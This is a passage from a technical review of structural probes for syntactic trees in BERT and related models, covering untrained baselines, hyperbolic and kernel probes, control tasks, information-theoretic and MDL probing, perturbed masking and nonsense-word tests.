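The second rotation, U, doesn't affect distances, so it can be dropped. The simplified probe can express the same distances as the original, and it scored almost the same (a UUAS of 82.47 against 82.29). Its advantage is that a stretch factor near zero identifies an axis that the probe doesn't use.

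The probe used 189 of BERT-large's 1,024 axes for tree distance and 399 for random trees, which fits the idea that memorising takes more axes than extracting a pattern. With a penalty for each axis used, the probe reached a correlation of 0.835 with 76 axes and 0.784 with 21. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) later compared the two kinds of probe on many models and found that their scores closely track each other, which suggests that extra dimensions matter little.

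Limisiewicz and Mareček then trained one rotation for several tasks together, with separate stretch factors for each. One of the tasks was predicting linear distance, which this kind of map does even better than predicting tree distance, with a correlation of 0.98 in the lower layers. A linear map can therefore recover both kinds of distance from BERT-large. At layer 16, the probe used 126 axes for tree distance and 70 for linear distance, with 23 in common. Two independent random sets of those sizes, drawn from 1,024 axes, would share only about nine.

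Tree distance shared no axes with a third distance, based on word meaning. This third distance measured how far apart two nouns or two verbs are in WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, such as "dog" to "animal". The overlap between trees and word order is therefore a real feature of these vectors or of the two tasks. Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute it to the fact that the relative position of two words often indicates a dependency link between them.

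### The same dimensions without the training

If dimensions alone produced trees, an untrained network of the same size should do as well as a trained one. The 2019 experiments made this comparison only for ELMo, where training added 17 points. Chi and colleagues made it for multilingual BERT. They replaced the weights of all its attention layers with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but kept its trained word and position vectors. These are the UUAS figures:

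| | English | Average of 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Word chain | 41.5 | 47.9 |
| Untrained attention layers | 57.4 | 52.9 |
| Trained model, probe trained on the ten other languages | 68.9 | 70.4 |
| Trained model, probe trained on the same language | 80.1 | 76.8 |

The 23-point gap in English between the untrained and trained models rules out dimensionality as the main source of the result. The third row is further evidence against memorisation, because a matrix never fitted to English trees still recovered more than two thirds of the English links, clearly more than a matrix fitted to English trees on the untrained model.

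The untrained model's 16-point lead over the word chain in English still needs explaining. It is about 40% of the trained model's lead, and the proportion for ELMo is similar. The untrained vectors contain each word's identity, its position and a random mixture of its surroundings. B can apparently learn from the gold trees how to turn some of this into links, such as those that usually join articles to nearby nouns, which means the probe does a little parsing itself.

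How much of a tree a probe can recover without learned context varies by language. In Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese, the untrained model scored below the baseline that links each word to the next. English, the language behind most claims about BERT's trees, is one of the languages where probes recover the most from vectors without learned context.

### Hyperbolic probes

Several researchers have replaced the probe's geometry and obtained higher scores. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of nodes in a regularly branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so this space seems well suited to trees. The probe maps BERT's vectors linearly to 64 dimensions, places them inside a ball with hyperbolic geometry and compares squared distances there with tree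 distances.

BERT-base's UUAS rose from 79.8 to 83.7, and BERT-large's rose from 81.7 to 85.9 at layer 16. The gains were largest for long sentences and for relations that span many words. When Chen and colleagues gradually flattened the space, the scores fell back to the original probe's level.

They argue that a good probe should be sensitive to syntax without being a better parser, and note that theirs scored no higher than the original on ELMo's context-free vectors or on the word chain. But they left out the untrained recurrent layer, the strongest of the 2019 baselines. Context-free vectors are a poor test because two occurrences of the same word have identical vectors, which no geometry can separate.

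An experiment in their appendix is more informative. They put a recurrent layer in front of each probe and trained it on the gold trees, so that the probe itself could combine information from different words. All these probes predicted distance and depth together, which lowers the scores a little:

| UUAS | Original geometry | Hyperbolic | Original, with recurrent layer | Hyperbolic, with recurrent layer |
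|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, context-free | 20.1 | 19.3 | 68.4 | 74.1 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 86.8 |

With the recurrent layer, vectors that contain no information about context reach 68.4 because the probe itself has learned to parse, which the linear map was meant to prevent. BERT-base's lead over these vectors shrinks from 54 points to 11.

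The last column is also evidence against treating the hyperbolic gain as a discovery about BERT. Once the probe can combine words, hyperbolic geometry adds almost 6 points even on the context-free vectors. Those vectors contain no tree, so this gain must come from the probe. It is about as large as the gain on BERT without the recurrent layer, although ELMo's layer 1 shows no gain.

The original geometry has enough room for these trees. Under squared distance, 64 Euclidean dimensions can hold an exact copy of any tree with up to 65 words. A hyperbolic probe may instead be easier to fit with a single matrix for all sentences. Chen and colleagues write that they cannot conclude that BERT's syntactic subspace is hyperbolic.

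### Kernel probes

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, draw a stronger conclusion from a different change. They kept the matrix B, and so the number of parameters, but passed its distances through a curve known as a radial basis function (RBF):

d_RBF² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖² / 2σ²)

They tested this on multilingual BERT in six languages. UUAS rose in all six, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and noted that the formula resembles the one BERT uses to compute attention weights.

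The conclusion doesn't follow, because the RBF distance always increases when ‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖ does. For any given B, it therefore ranks word pairs in the same order as the linear probe. UUAS and DSpr depend only on that order, so a linear probe with the same matrix recovers the same tree. Using the RBF distance led training to a better matrix, but the linear probe could have used that matrix too.

The training seems to have gone differently because the RBF distance can't exceed a fixed limit, while tree distances can be much larger. White and colleagues observe that training then gives little weight to distant pairs and concentrates on close ones, the ones that matter for UUAS. DSpr, which counts all pairs, rose in three of the languages and fell in the other three.

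Their linear baseline was also weak. Its English score of 58.0 is 22 points below what Chi and colleagues got from the same model. White and colleagues used the final layer instead of a middle one and no more than 12,000 sentences per language. According to their equations, they also used plain distance instead of squared distance. Plain distance can't match a branching tree exactly, so part of the RBF probe's advantage could come from this choice.

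Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce these results and designed their own version. On BERT's final layer, it scored 69.7 and the linear probe scored 66.7, but on BERT-large's the scores were only 60.8 and 60.1. Their printed formula reduces each word to a single number, which would put all the words on a line and make every minimum spanning tree an unbranched chain, so their program presumably does something else. A gain of less than one point on BERT-large is little reason to give up the linear map.

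### What does a successful linear probe prove?

The untrained baselines are an example of a wider problem, which *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) analyses for image models. A classic result about random features implies that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a large enough untrained network. In the paper's simulation, the property was the position of a point in a square, and a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly from a random network with only about 100 units.

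They therefore propose also predicting the vectors from the property, to measure how much of the variation in the vectors it accounts for. In the simulation, forward probes did equally well on the random network and a trained one, but the property accounted for about 20% of the variation in the random network and up to 99% in the trained one. For DINOv3, an image model with 768-dimensional vectors, a probe recovered the positions of objects with an R² of 0.88, but those positions accounted for only 18% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 2% in an untrained copy.

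Nobody appears to have run this test on BERT's trees. A low result would not refute Hewitt and Manning, who expected syntax to take up only part of the space. A tree confined to 64 dimensions could be real and still account for little of the variation in BERT's vectors. A low result would, however, count against the stronger claim that BERT organises its vectors mainly by syntax, which a probe score can't support.

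The random-feature result applies to very wide networks, and at BERT's width a probe still does far worse on the untrained model than on the trained one. Many newer language models have vectors several times as long. A probe might do much better on untrained versions of these models, so the gap between trained and untrained multilingual BERT may not hold for them.

Kutluozen and colleagues also recommend testing a probe under conditions that differ from its training, such as a new drawing style for the same scenes. The closest equivalent for BERT is to train the structural probe on one language and test it on another, where it still works but performs moderately worse.

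In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for tree distances in newer language models while the models worked out paths through small trees. Before training any probe, they reduced the vectors to the ten directions with the most variation. They also compared each probe with one trained on shuffled trees. Keeping more directions improved the probes' scores, but deleting the directions those probes found did less damage to the models' answers, so the extra dimensions mostly added information that the models relied on less.

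## Does the probe find the trees or learn them from its training data?

Hewitt and Manning trained the structural probe on gold trees, so the trees it recovers might come from that training instead of from BERT. Its scores on new sentences rule out simple memorisation, but the probe could still have learned general rules, as its results on untrained networks suggest. In that case, BERT would have supplied only information such as parts of speech and rough positions, and the probe would have built the trees from it.

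### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. (John Hewitt also co-wrote the structural-probe paper.) A control task has the same inputs and possible answers as a real task, but the correct answers are random. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one random answer, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. In the control version of part-of-speech tagging, "keys" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these random labels, so the probe must recognise each word and memorise its label.

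They then defined a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their other real task was to identify each word's head, the word it depends on. For the control version, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "keys" was assigned to the last word, its correct head would be the last word of any sentence it appeared in, such as "rattle" in "The keys to the cabinet rattle".

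Hewitt and Liang tested several kinds of probe on these two tasks, using the first layer of ELMo, not BERT. The networks in the table have 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
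| Dependency links | Network, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency links | Network, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. On dependency links, the probe with one hidden layer predicted links made by a meaningless rule slightly more accurately than real grammatical links, so its 92.3% accuracy on the real links is weak evidence about what ELMo contains.

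Restricting the probe often raised its selectivity. Limiting the part-of-speech network to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which zeroes random parts of the input during training, raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7 but did little to raise the networks'. The networks were still the most accurate on dependency links, and Hewitt and Liang suspect that a bilinear probe can't extract everything ELMo contains about trees.

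The bilinear probe is the closest of these to the structural probe. It scores a possible link between words i and j as h_jᵀAh_i, where A is a matrix it learns. The structural probe's distance expands to

‖Bh_i‖² + ‖Bh_j‖² − 2 h_iᵀBᵀBh_j

and the last term has the same form, with BᵀB in place of A. The bilinear probe's 82.4% on random links is therefore a warning that a probe without hidden layers can also learn a good deal from its training data.

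A comparison with an untrained recurrent layer is more reassuring. On that layer, the bilinear probe scored 79.9% on real links and about 84% on random ones. On ELMo's trained first layer, it scored 89.7% and about 83%. Training the language model raised the probe's score on real links by about ten points but did not raise it on random ones.

Selectivity is an imperfect measure of a probe because it also depends on the vectors. With the same linear probe, it was 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, which would make memorising harder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a more extreme case, in which a probe based on prompting scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite.

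*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects to the design of control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours ones that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language.

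Low selectivity is best treated as a warning that the probe could have produced the result by itself. High selectivity shows only that the probe would have done poorly at one particular kind of memorising, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) seems to go too far in taking it as a sign that a model "genuinely encodes" the property.

### What would a control task for trees look like?

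Hewitt and Liang's random links don't work for the structural probe because they don't form a tree. A word attached to itself may have no path to the other words, and therefore no tree distance to them.

Another option is to assign random labels to pairs of words. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) used this control for a probe that takes two words and predicts a property of the lowest point where their branches meet in the tree. According to the study, this makes the control harder, since there are far more pairs of words than words. A harder control makes any probe look more selective. Random labels also wouldn't suit the structural probe, because randomly chosen distances almost never form a tree.

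Limisiewicz and Mareček came closest to a control task for the structural probe when they tested it on random trees, which it could barely fit in any layer of BERT. They also calculated selectivity, the average correlation on their real tasks minus the correlation on random trees. It was 0.673 for the original probe and 0.726 for their simplified version. The real tasks included word meaning and word order, so these figures aren't specific to syntax.

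Trees drawn separately for each sentence follow no rule, so this experiment can test whether the probe memorises trees but not whether it learns rules from gold trees. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do have a rule for each word that also applies in new sentences.

A tree control could have such rules too. Give every word in the vocabulary a random rank, make the highest-ranked word in a sentence the root, and repeat this for the words to its left and to its right. If the ranks were "cabinet" 6, "keys" 5, "the" 3, "rattle" 2 and "to" 1, the example sentence would have this tree:

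```
cabinet
  keys
    The
    the
      to
  rattle
```

The words and their order completely determine this tree, just as they largely determine a grammatical tree, but nothing in BERT's training rewarded learning this one. A high score here would show that the structural probe can construct trees that BERT never represented.

A control can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Copying worked more often for early states, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The study shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main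 analysis still beat these controls.

The equivalent for BERT would be to shuffle tree distances among word pairs that are the same number of words apart. A probe that relied only on linear distance would do about as well on the shuffled distances as on the real ones. If the probe on BERT did much worse on the shuffled ones, the difference would measure how much information other than linear distance adds to its performance.

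Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, targeted another shortcut, the familiarity of word pairs. They ranked BERT's attention heads by how well they pick out links such as the one between a verb and its subject, then lowered the rank of heads that also responded to unrelated word pairs, or to pairs in which a changed word form had made the sentence ungrammatical. With the new ranking, the top heads did about 9 points better on linked words that rarely occur together, and they joined wrong pairs about 12 points less often. Some of what looked like syntax in BERT's attention was therefore a response to words that often occur together. The structural probe reads vectors instead of attention weights, so this result doesn't carry over to it directly.

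### The same matrix, trained as a parser

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked whether the structural probe's unusual training objective has any advantage over standard parsing methods. They kept its matrix B and its distance function but replaced the loss with one from an established parser, the structured perceptron:

loss = (total predicted length of the gold tree's links) − (total predicted length of the minimum spanning tree's links)

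With the earlier made-up predictions for "The keys to the cabinet rattle", the gold tree's five links have a total length of 5.4. The minimum spanning tree, which wrongly links "to" with the second "the", has a total length of 5.2, so the loss is 0.2. Training would reduce the loss by moving "to" closer to "cabinet" or farther from that "the". Once the gold tree is the shortest, the loss is zero and training on this sentence no longer changes the parser.

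The structural probe's own loss would still be above zero at that point because it includes the error for the second "the" and "rattle", which are 4 links apart but have a predicted distance of 3.3. The structural probe has to get the distances right for all 15 pairs, while the parser only needs to make linked words closer than the alternatives. As Hall Maudslay and colleagues explain, the parser could succeed by treating every pair as either "near" or "far".

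"A Tale of a Probe and a Parser" compares the structural probe with a parser, both trained on the final layer of multilingual BERT, in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher DSpr, which depends on the distances between all pairs of words, in every language. The paper calls these results "not surprising in the least", because each method did better on the measure closest to its own training objective.

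Hall Maudslay and colleagues also recomputed the distances by counting links in each predicted tree. The parser's DSpr was then only 0.0006 higher than the probe's on average. The parser got more links right, but its mistakes apparently distorted many of the longer paths. They tentatively recommend UUAS, which researchers understand better, and argue that anyone who introduces a new measure should justify it.

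A reviewer objected that the parser's loss has the tree built in, so the method can no longer show whether a probe discovered trees "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues accept the objection but reply that it applies equally to the structural probe, which trains on the same gold trees converted into tables of distances.

Their reply is correct about the training data, and it could go further. Both methods end by running a minimum spanning tree algorithm, which would return a tree even for random numbers. Getting a tree as output is therefore no evidence about BERT, and what matters is whether the tree is correct.

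However, the two losses test different claims. The parser's success shows that the tree is decodable, in that a linear map can recover many of its links. The structural probe also tests whether distances between unlinked words follow the tree, which is closer to the claim that BERT's vectors are organised like a tree. The original probe understates how decodable the tree is, at least in most of these languages, because the same kind of matrix can recover more links. But some of the parser's gain might come from learning rules more efficiently, and running both losses on an untrained BERT would help to show how much.

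### Can BERT contain more syntax than the sentence does?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice between a model that encodes structure and a probe that learns the task. They measure the information that a vector R provides about a grammatical label T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the vector. A result called the data-processing inequality states that no computation on a sentence can add information about its labels. For a sentence S,

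I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

BERT probably doesn't lose any information either. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain as much syntactic information as the sentence itself. Since we know this before doing any experiment, we would learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should train the most accurate probe they can, however complex. A less accurate probe only gives a looser lower bound on that information.

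The theorem also applies to an untrained BERT, which would contain all the information in the sentence as long as its vectors were distinct. Yet in English, the structural probe's UUAS was 23 points higher on trained multilingual BERT than on the untrained version. The probe must therefore be measuring something other than the amount of information.

Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In each of 11 languages, they trained 50 networks on each set of vectors and kept the best. BERT beat fastText at part-of-speech tagging in only five languages, but it did better at naming the relation between two linked words in all 11. Its gain on that second task, defined as the extra uncertainty it removed, ranged from 1.2% of the total uncertainty about the relation, H(T), in Turkish to 12.2% in English.

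They take this to mean that BERT doesn't encode much more syntax than a simple baseline. But the English figures can also support a more favourable reading:

| English dependency relations | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|
| Before seeing any vectors | 4.48 |
| With fastText vectors | 1.00 |
| With BERT vectors | 0.45 |

The gain of 0.55 bits is 12% of the original 4.48, but more than half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. The task is also much easier than finding a tree, because the probe receives both linked words and only has to name the relation. Someone who knows that "keys" and "rattle" are linked can easily guess that "keys" is the subject. Finding the link is harder, and with context-free vectors Hewitt and Manning's probe did far worse than the word chain.

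Some of the measured gains were negative. BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about Turkish parts of speech and fastText only 0.23, although BERT's vectors can't contain less information than the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues explain that networks with limited training data failed to extract all the information. Their own figures therefore partly measure how easy it is to extract.

They acknowledge the reply that BERT may make the syntax in a sentence easier to extract, even though it can't add any. They regard ease of extraction as the right goal for future work, but point out that it needs a proper definition, and that counting a probe's layers isn't one. Hewitt and Manning's claim is about ease of extraction, since it concerns what a linear map can recover. The theorem makes the mere presence of tree information trivial, but it doesn't refute that claim.

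### Measuring effort in bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from a model's vectors. In their setup, two people have the vectors, but only one has the correct labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A good probe saves bits because it predicts most of the labels. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey what the probe has learned.

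Voita and Titov calculated this total in two ways. The variational code adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed for the labels. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using a probe, and then both people train identical probes on it. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

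L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

where p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. In their experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later one increased the total sent to about twice as much. A probe that learns quickly therefore gives a short code, while one that needs most of the data gives a long code, even if both end up equally accurate.

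They first applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, again on ELMo. The lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits. The online code gave similar results.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real task (%) | Accuracy, control task (%) | Code length, real task | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
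| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

In the first row, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code. On layer 1, the variational method cut a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each down to 55 and 35 units for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on context-free vectors with ten different probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of the designs, but the random labels needed a longer code for all ten.

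They also compared trained and untrained versions of ELMo on naming the relation between two linked words, this time with the online code:

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy (%) | Code length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 80.9 | 175 |
| Layer 1, untrained | 90.3 | 106 |
| Layer 1, trained | 94.0 | 74 |

The trained layer's code is 30% shorter than the untrained layer's, a clearer difference than 3.7 points of accuracy. But the untrained layer already provides about two thirds of the trained layer's saving in bits over context-free vectors. Measured by compression ratio, which Voita and Titov emphasise, it achieves only about half of the improvement. By either measure, a random mixture of the surrounding words is already very useful to a probe trained on gold labels.

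These results are for ELMo and for labelling tasks, so they don't show how easily a probe could extract trees from BERT. Researchers would have to turn the structural probe's distances into probabilities to calculate a code length for it. The code might not be short. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment, layer 6 of BERT-base did worse than the input vectors when there were few examples, and those early errors would make an online code longer.

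### Recovering trees without training on them

A method that never trains on gold trees can't learn parsing rules from them. One such method could use BERT's own training task, filling in blanks. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect trees to matter in this task. If a probabilistic grammar generated the text, the best way to guess a missing word would be the Inside-Outside algorithm, which considers every tree the sentence could have. The paper also proves that a Transformer can run this algorithm on sentences of limited length. BERT might therefore benefit from computing something like a tree, but real English doesn't come from such a simple grammar, and the proof doesn't show that BERT runs the algorithm.

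Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured how much each word affects BERT's guess at every other word. To find the effect of "keys" on "rattle", they would:

1. Replace "rattle" with the blank marker and record BERT's vector at that position.
2. Replace "keys" with the blank marker as well, and record the vector for "rattle" again.
3. Take the distance between the two vectors as the impact of "keys" on "rattle".

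Repeating this for every ordered pair of words gives a table of impacts. The Eisner algorithm, a standard parsing method, then finds the tree with the highest total impact among trees whose links don't cross. This procedure doesn't fit a matrix.

Wu and colleagues applied it to BERT-base and scored the trees by the share of words with the correct head. This is stricter than UUAS because the direction of each link must also be right. They used 7,422 short newspaper sentences and 1,000 sentences of ordinary length from another treebank.

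| Method | Short sentences (%) | Ordinary sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word depends on the next | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Each word depends on the previous | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| Perturbed masking, untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| Perturbed masking, BERT | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Same, but with impact measured by word probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Same, but with links allowed to cross | 51.5 | 33.2 |

On ordinary sentences, BERT's lead over the better chain is only 6.7 points. Ignoring the direction of links widens the lead to 12.2 points (52.1 against 39.9). Wu and colleagues conclude that the links BERT has learned are mostly simple and local.

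The untrained model's result helps to answer the main objection to the structural probe. The structural probe, which learns from gold trees, recovered clearly more English links from untrained multilingual BERT than the word chain did. Perturbed masking, which uses no gold trees, did far worse on an untrained BERT than the better chain. The two methods and their scores differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that the structural probe learned its advantage over the chain on the untrained model from the gold trees. However, training BERT raises perturbed masking's score by more than 30 points, and gold trees can't explain that gain.

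The method does use some outside help. Wu and colleagues gave the parsing algorithm the root of each sentence, and did the same for the baselines. They also highlight the best of several settings, and the table shows that two of the others score below the better chain baseline on ordinary sentences. Choosing a setting by its score against the gold trees is a mild form of learning from them.

Reviewers called Wu and colleagues' results underwhelming. They replied that their scores are a lower bound, and that BERT's "natural" syntax need not match the one linguists designed. To test whether BERT's trees are useful anyway, they gave the trees to a system that classifies opinions in reviews. With BERT's trees, the system was right 76.0% of the time on laptop reviews, compared with 76.1% using an ordinary parser's trees and 74.4% using chains. On restaurant reviews, the figures were 81.2%, 81.0%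 and 80.8%. Since even the parser's trees barely beat chains on restaurant reviews, this task is a weak test of tree quality.

Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, repeated the experiment on the ordinary sentences and examined the errors. BERT's trees gave 58% of words a different head from the gold tree, which is just another way of stating Wu and colleagues' score. What is new is where the disagreements occur:

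| Word | Different head from the gold tree (%) |
|---|---|
| Subject of the root | 24 |
| Subject in a relative clause | 81 |
| Subject in a clausal complement | 92 |
| Object of the root | 15 |
| Object in a relative clause | 78 |
| Object in a clausal complement | 73 |

The method works fairly well for main clauses but poorly inside embedded ones, where a tree differs most from a chain. In 35% of the disagreements between BERT's tree and the gold tree, BERT's tree attached the word directly to the gold tree's root, usually the main verb. In "I don't know why I chose her", for example, it attached "why" to "know" instead of "chose". A preference for neighbouring words can't explain this, because the links in BERT's trees were slightly longer on average than those in the gold trees (3.66 words against 3.52).

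Buder-Gröndahl suggests that the main verb helps BERT guess many other words in a sentence, so hiding it changes many of BERT's vectors. He questions whether BERT should be compared to human grammar at all. But his explanation also supports a less drastic conclusion, that the pull towards the root could come from treating influence as grammar, even if BERT's vectors represent embedded clauses correctly. Perturbed masking measures influence, and a word can strongly influence a guess without being the head of the missing word. Telling the algorithm which word is the root may add to this pull.

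Some of the disagreements are only differences of convention. The gold trees here follow Universal Dependencies, while BERT's trees often attach prepositions as the Stanford scheme does. Prepositions account for about 14% of the disagreements, and some of these would count as correct under a different scheme. But no mainstream theory of grammar attaches "why" to "know".

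## Is what the probe recovers syntax, and by which theory of grammar?

Besides word order and rules learned from gold trees, the probe could be using the meanings of words. Keys rattle more often than cabinets, so if BERT's vectors reflect that, a probe could link "keys" to "rattle" in "The keys to the cabinet rattle" without any grammar. Linguists separate grammar from meaning with nonsense sentences. In Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", English speakers still know that "ideas" is the subject of "sleep". A probe that recovers syntax should do about as well on such sentences as on ordinary ones.

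### Sentences with invented words

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* with invented words, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They took one-syllable strings that look like English words, added regular endings such as the plural "-s", and used them to replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the same grammatical form. The example sentence might become "The blonks to the frusk glane". The word order and function words such as "the" and "to" stay the same, so the gold tree doesn't change. Their list had no past-tense verbs, so some real content words remained.

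Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary web text, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 (a left-to-right model). They scored the structural probe by DSpr and the parser-style probe, which only has to make the gold tree the shortest one, by UUAS.

Both probes did worse on invented words with every model. The parser-style probe lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points across the three models, but on BERT it still beat the best-matched baseline by 20.4 points. That baseline joins each word's context-free vector to BERT's vector for the word's position, so it contains the words and their order but nothing about how they affect one another.

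The structural probe's results look worse. This is its lead in DSpr over a baseline that guesses the most frequent tree for each sentence length:

| Model | Lead on ordinary words | Lead on invented words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2 fell to 0.580, just below the word chain's 0.584.

BERT's lead over the baseline shrank by 53%, but its own correlation fell by only 0.041. The baseline ignores the words, so it scores the same on both versions of the test. The percentage looks large because BERT's lead was small to begin with.

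### Why the most frequent tree scores well

To build this baseline, Maudslay and Cotterell grouped the training sentences by length. For each length, they counted how often the gold trees link each pair of positions, such as the second word and the fifth, and chose the tree with the highest total count. Every five-word test sentence therefore gets the same tree. They had too few sentences longer than 40 words, so they used the word chain for those.

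This tree has at least as many correct links as the word chain on its training sentences, because the chain is one of the candidate trees. It can also reflect patterns in English that the chain misses, such as the main verb's tendency to come early.

Maudslay and Cotterell point out that short sentences leave few trees to choose from. By Cayley's formula, n words have n^(n−2) possible undirected trees, which is 125 for five words. Some are much more common than others, and a probe could exploit that. For 20 words, however, the formula gives about 2.6 × 10²³ trees, so a small choice of trees can't explain a good score on longer sentences, and the uneven frequency of links must matter more.

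Adding the direction and type of each link makes guessing much harder. With 36 types, five words have 5 × 125 × 36⁴ possible trees, or just over a billion.

### What the lower scores show

Maudslay and Cotterell argue that existing probes use clues from meaning and so can't support claims about syntax alone. They don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The weakness may lie in the probes, which were trained only on ordinary sentences. They say a fair test would also train the probes on sentences with invented words, but they didn't have enough of those words to do it.

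Invented words also remove grammatical information along with meaning. BERT never saw "glane" in training, so it could not have learned whether the word takes an object, as "chop" does, or introduces a clause, as "think" does. Many linguists would count this information as part of syntax. A lower score could therefore mean that BERT lacks grammatical information about the words.

Maudslay and Cotterell may have lowered the probe's scores further by the way they handled unfamiliar words, which BERT splits into pieces. They gave the probe only the vector of the first piece, whereas Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of all the pieces. The first piece of an invented plural may not include its "-s", one of the few grammatical clues left in the sentence. BERT's attention can pass that information to the first piece, but the probe no longer gets it directly.

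### Nonsense made from real words

Using real words in meaningless combinations avoids most of these problems. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* replaced a third or two thirds of the words in newspaper sentences with words that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical context. For example, a sentence saying that Mr. Vinken was chairman of a company was changed to say that he was "growth without" it. The researchers used nonsense sentences for both training and testing, as Maudslay and Cotterell recommended, and took the replacement words for the training and test sentences from different parts of the corpus.

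Their probes predicted phrase structure instead of dependency links. They report that the probes still did well on nonsense sentences for all four models they tested, including BERT-base. But they also replaced function words ("of" became "without" in their example), so some of the sentences are probably ungrammatical as well as meaningless.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, addressed this by replacing only content words. Each replacement must have appeared elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For instance, a verb with an object can only be replaced by another verb that takes one. Further rules for each language correct details such as the choice between "a" and "an". Two annotators judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that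 matched only parts of speech and word forms.

Arps and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sentences from five treebanks, then tested them on both the original and the nonsense versions of new sentences. Their probe uses one linear map for distances, like the structural probe's, and another to name each word's relation to its head. These are the results for multilingual BERT:

| Language | Correct head, ordinary (%) | Correct head, nonsense (%) | Drop |
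|---|---|---|---|
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 3.4 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 4.4 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 3.2 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 3.8 |
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 7.3 |

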